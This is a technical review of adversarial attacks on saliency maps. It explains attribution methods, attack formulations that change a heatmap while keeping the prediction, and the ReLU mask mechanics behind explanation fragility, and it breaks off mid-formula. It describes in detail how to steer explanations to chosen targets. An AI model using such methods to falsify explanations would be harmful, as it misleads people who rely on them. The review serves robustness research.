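# Robustness of saliency explanations to adversarial manipulation

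## What a saliency map is computed from, and what an attack on it changes

A saliency map, or heatmap, scores each feature of an input by how much it mattered to a neural network's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and software usually draws the scores as an image of the same size, bright where the scores are high. A clinician whose software labels a scan "malignant" might examine the bright region first, or take the biopsy there. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) use this example in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* to explain why it matters that a change too small to see can move the bright region without changing the label.

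An explanation attack deliberately changes a saliency map. It might do this by altering what happens inside the network, by exploiting the procedure that turns the network's state into a map, or both. The mechanism matters for deciding what to repair. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) describe an open debate over whether to patch the explanation methods or improve the models.

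### From the image to the class score, and back

A network trained to sort photographs into a thousand classes receives each image as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights set in training, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum $z$. This function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image. The on/off pattern is the record of which ReLU units have activations above zero.

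The last layer produces a class score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the scores instead of the probabilities, because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall.

The gradient of $S_c$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, the rates at which the score would change if each input number changed slightly. One backward pass computes all of them. It starts at the class score and works towards the image, multiplying by the weights at each layer. At each ReLU it lets the signal through if the unit was on and blocks it if the unit was off. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution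 methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the result as a sum over all paths $p$ that lead from input $i$ to the score:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p} \Big( \prod w_p \prod f'(z)_p \Big)$$

Here $w_p$ are the weights along the path and $f'(z)_p$ the slopes of the nonlinear functions on it. A ReLU has slope 1 when on and 0 when off, so only paths whose units are all on contribute. (Where a network has max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring activations, the backward pass also needs the record of which neighbour won.)

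For example, suppose a toy network has two inputs, no biases and two hidden ReLU units. Unit A receives $x_1 + x_2$, unit B receives $x_1 - x_2$, and the score is the activation of A plus three times that of B. For the input (2, 1), the activations are 3 and 1, the score is 6, and the gradient is (4, −2). For the input (1, 2), A again has activation 3 but B is off, so the score is 3 and the gradient is (1, 1). Doubling (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles both activations but leaves the gradient at (4, −2), since the same units are on.

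### The attribution methods and their ingredients

An attribution method is the procedure that computes a map from a network and an input. The oldest one for deep networks simply displays the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues justify it by analogy with a linear model $w^T x + b$, where the size of each weight shows the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. Their map takes the absolute value of the gradient and, for colour images, the largest value over a pixel's channels:

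$$M_{\text{pixel}} = \max_{\text{channels}} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

The absolute value has a cost. As Ancona and colleagues note, it hides whether a pixel counts for the class or against it.

Gradient × Input keeps the sign and multiplies by the pixel's own value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In the toy network at (2, 1) it gives 8 and −2, which add up to the score of 6. Multiplying by the input makes the map depend directly on pixel values. If black is coded as zero, a black ball on a white background always scores zero in the map, and a sharp edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

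Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient assigns the only input no importance at all. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of features and is often a black image:

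$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

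The drawback is that the attributions depend on the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives one half, while with (1, 0), the first receives nothing and the second receives everything. Both results are valid because the two baselines define different comparisons.

SmoothGrad also averages, this time over noisy copies of the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the gradient at a pixel can swing widely between two images that look identical and that the network classifies correctly. They therefore take the mean of $n$ gradient maps:

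$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range usually gave the clearest maps, and averaging over more than about 50 noisy copies made little further difference. Sarpong and Commey show that, if the maps keep their signs, this average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the score function.

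*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP redistributes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, so that each layer's relevance adds up to the same total. The basic rule divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their activations times the connecting weights.

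On its face, then, LRP depends on the sizes of the activations in a way that the gradient does not. Much of that dependence cancels. When relevance passes from unit $k$ through $j$ to $i$, unit $i$ receives

$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j} \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k} \, R_k$$

and the intermediate activation $a_j$ drops out. Shrikumar and colleagues used this cancellation to show that the basic rule reduces to Gradient × Input in ReLU networks, provided the denominators include the biases. Other versions of LRP behave differently. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, use one that counts only positive weights. Its denominators no longer equal the activations, nothing cancels, and the sizes matter.

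For a ReLU network the ingredients are as follows. Weights enter every method.

| Method | Input values as a factor | Sizes of hidden activations | On/off pattern | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | no | no | at the image | none |
| Gradient × Input | yes | no | at the image | zero, implicitly |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | no | all along the line from the baseline | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | no | at each noisy copy | none |
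| LRP, basic rule | yes | cancel out | at the image | none |
| LRP, positive weights only | yes | yes | at the image | none |

The "no" entries in the third column hold because a ReLU's slope is always 0 or 1. If a smoothly curved function replaces the ReLU, the slope varies with $z$, so the gradient also depends on magnitudes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes Grad-CAM as a weighted sum of one layer's activation maps, so it uses activations directly.

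### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $E(x)$ for the explanation of image $x$, $\delta$ for the change to the image and $D$ for some measure of explanation distance. Ghorbani and colleagues pose the attack as

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(E(x), E(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{class}(x + \delta) = \text{class}(x)$$

The first condition prevents any single input number from changing by more than $\epsilon$. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$, which allows a few larger changes if the rest stay small. The second condition keeps only the winning class fixed, so the network's confidence may change. Dombrowski and colleagues require the whole output vector $g(x)$ to stay nearly constant.

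They also have a different aim. The problem above is untargeted, in that any sufficiently different map will do. A targeted attack steers the map towards something the attacker has chosen. For a chosen map $T$, Dombrowski and colleagues minimise

$$\|E(x + \delta) - T\|^2 + \gamma \, \|g(x + \delta) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets how heavily a change in output counts. Ghorbani and colleagues have a looser targeted version, which only concentrates the importance scores in a chosen region of the image. A targeted success is the more worrying result for anyone relying on the map, since the attacker can make it point at something plausible.

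All of these are input attacks, which leave the weights fixed. A model attack leaves the images alone and changes the weights or structure, keeping the predictions nearly the same, so that explanations of unaltered images come out wrong. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains geometrically why this is possible. Natural images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel arrays. A function's values on that surface don't determine its slopes at right angles to the surface, and the paper proves that an attacker can choose those slopes freely. The attacker can therefore rewrite much of the gradient while keeping the outputs on real images. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Gradients meet this requirement, but it offers no protection here because the original and manipulated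 networks agree on the data and differ elsewhere. Backdoor attacks combine both kinds, planting a weakness in the model that a pattern in the input later triggers.

### Measuring how far a map has moved

The choice of $D$ affects what counts as a successful attack. Four similarity measures are common, and subtracting the similarity from one gives a distance.

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common. Spearman's rank correlation puts all pixels in order of importance and compares the two orderings, with 1 for identical order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves:

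$$r = \frac{\sum_i (e_i - \bar{e})(e'_i - \bar{e}')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i - \bar{e})^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_i (e'_i - \bar{e}')^2}}$$

where $e_i$ and $e'_i$ are the scores of pixel $i$ in the two maps and the bars mark averages. Structural similarity (SSIM) treats the maps as pictures. It compares small windows of them for average brightness, contrast and pattern, then averages over the windows, so that unlike the other three it takes account of where pixels lie relative to their neighbours.

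These measures can disagree badly. Chen and colleagues show two altered versions of one image's saliency map. The version numerically closer to the original shares only 36 per cent of the original's top 50 pixels, while the other shares 92 per cent. A distance that treats all pixels alike can stay small even when the few pixels a person would look at have been reshuffled. Rank correlation has a related weakness, because most of the tens of thousands of pixels it ranks are dim ones that nobody inspects.

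Saliency maps also differ without any attack, depending on the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An attack that lowers the rank correlation to 0.5 therefore changes the map about as much as switching methods can.

### Activations or explanation?

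There is also more than one way to measure activation distance. One measure is the Euclidean distance between a layer's activations for the original and altered images, divided by the norm of the original activations. Another is the number of units that switched on or off. The two can give very different answers for the same pair of images, so a distance means little unless it comes with the layer and measure used. Once the layer, the measure and a threshold for "moved" are chosen, every attempted attack falls into one of four cells.

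| | Explanation stays close | Explanation moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Activations stay close** | The attack has failed | A small change in the network's state has become a large change in the map |
| **Activations move** | The network's state has changed and the map does not register it | The map may be following a real change inside the network |

The attack problem limits how much the image and the output can change, but not how much any layer in between can change. A successful attack belongs somewhere in the right-hand column, and only measuring the activations can show which row it belongs in.

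An input attack in the upper right cell changes the network's internal state as well as the explanation. With the weights and the method fixed, the input and the network state it produces fully determine the map (for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the states at the noisy copies or along the line). In a ReLU network without max-pooling, for example, the plain gradient stays exactly the same unless a unit switches on or off. Any change in the gradient map therefore means that at least one activation has changed, though the change may be minute if the unit was close to zero. A Gradient × Input map can also change because the pixel values did, but if no unit switches, that change is only $\delta_i$ times the old gradient.

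An altered image can affect the explanation only through the network's activations. The remaining questions are how far the activations moved, in which units, and how strongly the attribution method magnified the movement. The literature suggests that both the activations and the attribution method contribute. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, tie the stability of explanations partly to the curvature of the network's function, and add that some methods produce explanations that change faster than the function does. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) traces instability in the gradient to rapid fluctuations of activations in the middle layers. Smoothing those layers during training made the maps more stable.

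Model attacks are different because they change the weights, and the activations may not reveal that change. Once the weights differ, equal activations at some layer no longer guarantee equal maps, so a model attack can produce a case that literally fits the upper right cell.

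## Changing an image so that the heatmap changes and the prediction does not

Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first adversarial attack on saliency maps. The paper circulated from 2017 and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. Most later input attacks follow the same plan but change either the attacker's aim or how much the attacker needs to know about the network.

### Pushing the map away from the original

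The attack starts from the original image $x^0$ and takes 300 small steps. At each step, the attacker works out how a dissimilarity $D$ between the original and current maps would respond to each input number, and moves every number by the same amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises $D$:

$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x^0, x^{p-1})\big)$$

If a step moves a pixel value more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the attacker resets it to that limit. The steps do not constrain the prediction, so at the end the attacker discards any resulting images that the network no longer assigns to the original class. From the rest, the attacker picks the one with the largest $D$.

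Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of $D$, all using maps rescaled to sum to one so that only the relative importance of pixels counts.

- The top-$k$ version, $D = -\sum_{i \in B} E(x)_i$, drains importance from the set $B$ of the $k$ pixels that scored highest in the original map.
- The centre-of-mass version, $D = \|C(x) - C(x^0)\|_2$, shifts the map's average position $C$, in which each pixel counts in proportion to its score.
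- The target-region version, $D = \sum_{i \in A} E(x)_i$, gathers importance in an area $A$ of the attacker's choice.

The main test used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and a pre-trained network, SqueezeNet. A second test used the much smaller images in CIFAR-10. The heatmaps came from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels.

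When random noise raised or lowered every input value by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, the original and noisy maps shared on average fewer than 30 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels, whichever method produced them. (Two unrelated maps of some 50,000 pixels would share about 2 per cent.) The top-$k$ and centre-of-mass attacks were about equally effective, and both lowered the overlap and the rank correlation much further than noise of the same size. The predicted class always stayed the same, and the confidence hardly changed. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

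Top-$k$ overlap exaggerates how much noise changes a heatmap's appearance. Noise rearranged importance within small areas but left the map's overall shape largely unchanged, whereas the centre-of-mass attack visibly moved the bright region. Displacement of the centre of mass matched the change a person sees better than the other measures Ghorbani and colleagues compared. A fall in top-$k$ overlap therefore means little without a noise baseline for comparison.

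The target-region attack has no average results because each image needs its own region. In one example, the network labels a photograph "trailer truck" before and after the attack, but the map's focus moves from the truck to a cloud above it. This worked for all three attribution methods.

For the attack to succeed, some directions of change must affect the map much more than the score. Ghorbani and colleagues show with a two-layer network why such directions exist. Let the score be $S = \sum_j v_j \, g(w_j \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a smooth activation function. A small step $\delta$ then changes the gradient by approximately

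$$\sum_j v_j \, g''(w_j \cdot x)\,(w_j \cdot \delta)\, w_j$$

If the weight vectors $w_j$ are orthogonal, the step that changes the gradient most points along the one with the largest $|v_j \, g''(w_j \cdot x)| \, \|w_j\|^2$. The score rises fastest along the gradient, which is a linear combination of all the weight vectors, so the two directions generally differ.

Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the angle between these directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, in a trained network with smooth activation functions, and describe them as orthogonal. This is expected, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. The measurement confirms that an attacker can change the map without changing the score, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of fragility have separate causes. Ghorbani and colleagues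 attribute both partly to the large number of inputs. They did not measure hidden activations.

### Making the map match a chosen picture

Dombrowski and colleagues first demonstrate their targeted attack by making the heatmap of an ordinary photograph spell out "this explanation was manipulated".

Their loss includes the change in the output, so the output influences every step. The loss has no term for the change in the image. They keep pixel values within the valid range and check afterwards how closely the altered image resembles the original.

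Gradient descent on this loss meets an obstacle that Ghorbani and colleagues also had to get round. Because the plain gradient of a ReLU network changes only when a unit switches, an attacker who asks which tiny change to the image would bring the map closer to the target gets the answer zero for every pixel. In mathematical terms, the slope of the map depends on the second derivative of the ReLU, which is zero everywhere except at the kink. Both groups replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation, the softplus, while they compute the steps:

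$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

For large $\beta$ this curve lies very close to the ReLU, but its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping, so the map responds at least slightly to every change in $z$. After altering the image, the attackers restore the ReLU and test the image on the original network. Dombrowski and colleagues usually raise $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the optimisation. They needed values from 30 to 300 for DenseNet-121, because at lower values the softplus map did not resemble the ReLU map they were attacking.

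Their main experiment used VGG-16, a pre-trained convolutional network, and 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods. In each run they drew two images at random, used one image's map as the target, and altered the other image until its map matched. Four of the methods were the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and the version of LRP that counts only positive weights. The other two were guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradient signals at each ReLU, and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data.

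For all six methods, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was on the order of 0.001. Attacks on the gradient maps of ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121 gave similar results. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the effect to the strong curvature of the network's output function, and found that smoothing the explanation makes the attack harder.

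Researchers still use this attack to test attribution methods. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) runs it on 100 pairs of ImageNet images with VGG-16 to compare a new method with five older ones. The new method's maps stayed closest to the originals, as measured by structural similarity and Pearson correlation. The attacker has to differentiate the map, so the comparison excludes methods whose maps can't be differentiated.

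Dombrowski and colleagues recorded the class scores and probabilities but not the hidden activations, and a constant output is weak evidence that those stayed constant too. The last hidden layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 units that feed 1,000 class scores, so its activations can move in at least 3,096 independent directions without changing any score.

The toy network with units A and B illustrates the same point. The input (2, 1) gives activations of 3 and 1, a score of 6 and a gradient of (4, −2). The input (2.5, 3.5) also gives a score of 6, but with activations of 6 and 0 and a gradient of (1, 1). An attacker would have to stay much closer to the original input, but the example shows that different activations can produce the same output. The VGG-16 experiments do not show how far the activations moved.

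### Attacks without the network's weights

Both attacks require the weights, because the attacker differentiates through the network. AttaXAI, the attack introduced in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022), needs only the network's outputs and the saliency map for each image the attacker submits. An online service that displays a heatmap beside each prediction would supply both.

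AttaXAI uses essentially the same two-term loss $L$ as Dombrowski and colleagues, but estimates its slope by trial and error. The attacker makes $\lambda$ noisy copies $z_k$ of the current image $\hat{x}$, submits them all, and computes the loss of each. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate is

$$\nabla_{\hat{x}} L \approx \frac{1}{\lambda \sigma^2} \sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} L(z_k)\,(z_k - \hat{x})$$

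The attacker gives more weight to noise that led to a high loss, then moves the image in the direction opposite to the weighted noise. Since the attacker never takes a derivative through the network, the flat stretches of the ReLU gradient no longer hinder the attack, and the softplus is unnecessary.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues attacked 100 image pairs in each setting, using 50,000 queries per image. The settings covered five attribution methods and four combinations of network and data set. The predicted class stayed the same throughout, and in their examples the manipulated maps look very much like the targets. They conclude that the plain gradient is the least robust method and guided backpropagation the most robust. However, the robustness of guided backpropagation depends on the network, and on Inception-v3 it was among the easiest methods to manipulate.

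The numerical results are also less impressive than they look. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the average squared error between the manipulated map and its target fell from $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ after 10,000 queries to $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ after 50,000. If the maps sum to one, as they do in the experiments of Dombrowski and colleagues, the average pixel of a 224 × 224 map scores only 0.00002, or $4 \times 10^{-10}$ when squared, so the typical error would be larger than the typical score. Over the same interval, the error between the altered and original images more than tripled. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance doesn't always make an attack more convincing. They did not measure activations, which an attacker with this level of access could not see.

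Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, do away with the optimisation too. Their attack takes a single step:

1. Find the class that the network ranks second for the original image, say "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. From a collection of images, take the one that the network most confidently labels "cat", and compute its saliency map.
3. Select the highest-scoring positive features in that map.
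4. At those positions only, mix a small proportion $\alpha$ of the cat image into the dog image.

They tested this on pre-trained versions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector. Each layer updates these vectors using attention weights, which set how much each patch draws on every other patch.

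The table gives the change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total, with $\alpha = 0.03$. The first number in each cell is for the attack and the second for Gaussian noise. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT results over several reference images.

| Network and method | 1% of features | 5% of features | 20% of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain gradient | 24.9 / 22.2 | 41.1 / 34.5 | 56.4 / 45.7 |
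| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 11.5 / 15.1 | 27.2 / 29.1 | 49.0 / 41.9 |
| ViT-B/16, plain gradient | 22.3 / 8.8 | 40.5 / 17.7 | 57.7 / 30.3 |
| ViT-B/16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 25.9 / 11.0 | 54.2 / 23.2 | 88.6 / 41.1 |

On ResNet-18, the attack changes the map only slightly more than noise does, and with few features it sometimes changes it less. On the transformer, it changes the map roughly twice as much as noise does. The mean change in confidence stays below 1.5 percentage points in all these settings. The attack also alters the image somewhat more than the noise does, so the comparison favours the attack. In addition, the measure would register a 100 per cent change if every score in a map doubled, although the displayed heatmap would look the same. Pesce and colleagues did not measure activations.

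### Vision transformers

Under an optimised attack, a transformer was less vulnerable than a convolutional network, the opposite of what Pesce and colleagues conclude. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and attacked the gradient maps of both in the same way. They scaled every map to length one and measured the distance between the original and attacked maps, which can be at most 2. The average distance was 0.61 for ResNet-50 and 0.11 for the transformer, equivalent to angles of about 36 and 6 degrees.

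Several differences could explain the disagreement. Mehrpanah and colleagues ignore changes in the overall strength of a map, which Pesce and colleagues count. Their transformer used ReLUs, whereas most transformers use a smooth function called GELU, and it was less accurate than their ResNet-50 (67 against 77 per cent). Training also has a large effect. When they trained ResNet-50 with a higher learning rate, its average fell to 0.10, level with the transformer's. So gradient maps of both transformers and convolutional networks are open to attack, but the evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the two architectures.

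The softplus replacement matters less for transformers, because GELU already has a useful second derivative. Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid the replacement even in ReLU networks, by explaining the logarithm of the class probability instead of the class score:

$$\log p_c = S_c - \log \sum_j e^{S_j}$$

The last term is curved, so the map changes smoothly with the image. In a ReLU network, though, the attacker learns from this only how the balance between class probabilities shifts. The switching of hidden units contributes nothing to the slope, so the method may understate what an attacker using softplus could do to ResNet-50.

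Transformers also allow maps built from attention weights, such as attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributed. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that how far an attention layer's weights can shift depends on how concentrated the attention can become, and argue that the curvature of the network's function does not determine this shift. Results for gradient maps therefore don't carry over to attention maps. Since attention weights are activations, an attack that changes a rollout map must also change the network's internal state.

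*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which used noise and edits instead of adversarial attacks, reports that gradient-based maps were much less stable than attention maps in a detector of AI-generated images. Slight noise changed the maps of three gradient-based methods by about as much as the maps' own magnitude. In a separate stability test, attention rollout kept a rank correlation above 0.99. The tests used different measures, so the numbers are not directly comparable. A stable map is also not necessarily a good one, since a constant map that ignored the image scored perfectly.

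Only one of these input attacks comes with a measurement of an internal activation. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks three vision transformers from the CLIP family. CLIP models represent images and captions as vectors in a common space and label an image with the nearest caption. They produce a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector, the CLS embedding, for the whole image. The heatmap shows how similar each patch vector is to the caption's vector.

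The X-Shift attack uses gradients to move the patch vectors towards a different caption, such as "ground", while keeping the CLS embedding close to the original label. It resembles the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, but the attacker chooses a target caption instead of a complete target map. The effect was moderate. The reported overlaps imply that the attacked maps kept 62 to 71 per cent of their top patches on ImageNet and 84 to 93 per cent on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. It is unclear which part of the loss changes the maps, because a version without the main term meant to change them displaced more of the top patches than the full attack did.

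Babadi and Karimipour compared the CLS embeddings before and after the attack. In seven of nine settings the cosine similarity was 0.93 or higher. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16 it was 0.805, an angle of about 36 degrees, while no caption's probability changed by more than 0.004. They describe the global representation as largely unchanged, but 36 degrees is a considerable change. The small probability changes are poor evidence that the representation was stable, because ordinary attacks in the same paper flipped the predicted label with changes as small as 0.0014. The heatmap depends only on the patch vectors and the caption's vector, and the caption's vector stays fixed, so the patch vectors must have changed as well.

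## How a small change in activations becomes a large change in the gradient

A gradient-based heatmap can change drastically even when the network's activations barely change. When the input to a ReLU unit rises from just below zero to just above it, the score hardly changes, but the unit's derivative jumps from 0 to 1, which adds the unit's full contribution to the gradient.

### The gradient as a product of weights and masks

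Let $W_l$ be the weight matrix of hidden layer $l$, and $w_c$ the weights that connect the last hidden layer to the score of class $c$. Write the on/off pattern of each layer as a mask $M_l(x)$, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. With $L$ hidden layers, the sum over paths of Ancona and colleagues then becomes a matrix product:

$$\nabla S_c(x) = W_1^\top M_1(x)\, W_2^\top M_2(x) \cdots W_L^\top M_L(x)\, w_c$$

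Only the masks depend on the image, so the gradient stays the same as long as no unit switches on or off. Convolutions and average pooling fit the formula because they are fixed matrices. Max-pooling needs a second kind of mask, which lets the signal through only at the location of the maximum. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the score $\max(w_1 \cdot x, \, w_2 \cdot x)$, whose gradient is either $w_1$ or $w_2$. When the two products are nearly equal, a tiny change in the image can switch the gradient from one to the other while the score hardly changes.

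An input attack on the plain gradient therefore has to switch at least one ReLU unit on or off, or change which value is the maximum in at least one max-pooling window. The formula may not hold when a unit's input is exactly zero, because the ReLU has no derivative there. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) states that the formula gives the true gradient for almost every input.

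A ReLU unit can flip on or off without changing the gradient. The function $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 on both sides of zero even though both units flip there. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) also mentions that if a whole layer is off, units in other layers can flip without affecting the output.

Suppose that a single unit $j$ flips. It receives the sum $z_j$ and has activation $a_j$. The gradient then changes by

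$$\pm \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j} \, \nabla z_j$$

The first factor is how much the unit's activation affects the score, and the second is how much each input number affects the unit. The activation $a_j$ does not appear, so a unit that has just switched on contributes as much to the gradient as it would with a large activation.

### One flip in a network of two units

Take two inputs and two hidden units:

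$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(10x_2 - 10x_1 - 0.05), \qquad f = h_1 + h_2$$

| Input | Activations | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1.01) | (1, 0.05) | 1.05 | (−9, 10) |
| (0.99, 0.996) | (0.99, 0.01) | 1 | (−9, 10) |

At (1, 1) the second unit receives −0.05, so it is off. Raising $x_2$ by 0.01 brings the sum to 0.05, which switches the unit on and adds its weights, (−10, 10), to the gradient. The gradient turns by 132 degrees and becomes more than 13 times as long. A map of absolute values would give all the importance to $x_1$ before the change and slightly more to $x_2$ than to $x_1$ after it. The output need not change at all, since the third input is only 0.011 away from (1, 1) and gives exactly the same output. It therefore meets even the strict condition that Dombrowski and colleagues set for their attack.

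The activations moved by only 5 per cent at the second input and 1.4 per cent at the third, measured by Euclidean distance relative to the original activations. By that measure they hardly changed, but one of the two units switched on, so it is also true that half the units flipped.

The first measure, Euclidean distance, is a poor guide to changes in the plain gradient. The second unit switches on as $x_2$ passes 1.005, and just beyond that point its activation is arbitrarily close to zero, but the gradient is already (−9, 10). No threshold on the distance, however strict, can therefore rule out a changed map. If no units flip, the gradient is certain to be unchanged, but a count of flips gives every flip the same weight, whether or not it matters to the score.

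A barely active unit can also hide from the gradient part of what a strongly active unit responds to. Satkiewicz and colleagues give the example of $\text{ReLU}(w_1 \cdot x) - \text{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot x)$, where $w_2$ is a copy of $w_1$ with many entries set to zero. While both units are active, the entries they share cancel, so the gradient is zero at those pixels. When the second unit switches off, those pixels appear in the map at full strength, although the first unit was already responding to them.

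The same paper offers evidence that masks matter in trained networks too. Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced the hard masks with gradual ones during the backward pass only. For VGG11 and 1,000 ImageNet images, a measure of the map's sensitivity to small changes in the image fell from 0.90 to 0.21. The activations were identical in both conditions, so only the attribution step can explain the drop. A faithfulness score also rose from 0.46 to 0.61, so the maps did not become steadier merely by depending less on the network. However, the test did not use optimised attacks.

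### Linear regions and the distance to the nearest flip

Inputs that share an on/off pattern form a linear region. Within it, each sum $z_j$ is a linear function of the input, so keeping unit $j$ on (or off) confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show that the region is the intersection of these half-spaces, a convex polyhedron. Crossing one of its faces flips the corresponding unit. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, write the score inside a region $P$ as $w_P \cdot x + b_P$, so the gradient is $w_P$ throughout the region. The score is continuous across the boundary between two regions, but its gradient jumps.

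The distance from an image to the boundary of unit $j$ is the size of $z_j$ divided by the fastest rate at which $z_j$ can change. The smallest such distance is the stable radius:

$$r(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2}$$

A change to the image with a Euclidean length below $r$ cannot flip any unit, so the gradient provably stays the same. At (1, 1) in the example, the first unit's boundary is at distance 1 and the second's is at $0.05 / \sqrt{200} \approx 0.0035$. The step to (1, 1.01) is almost three times as long as the distance to the second boundary. If the attacker is instead limited in how much each input number can change, the same formula works with the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\nabla z_j$ in the denominator.

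One forward pass gives all the $z_j$, but computing the radius also requires the gradient of every hidden unit, and a separate backward pass for each would be slow. Lee and colleagues freeze the masks, which makes the network linear. They then feed it an all-zero input and one input for each coordinate, with a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the results for the all-zero input from the others gives the derivatives of all units at once. In their tests, this made a training step about 12 times faster than using backward passes. The method does not directly support max-pooling, and they suggest average pooling instead.

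To enlarge the radius, they add a penalty to the training loss. In its simplest form, for $N$ hidden units, it is

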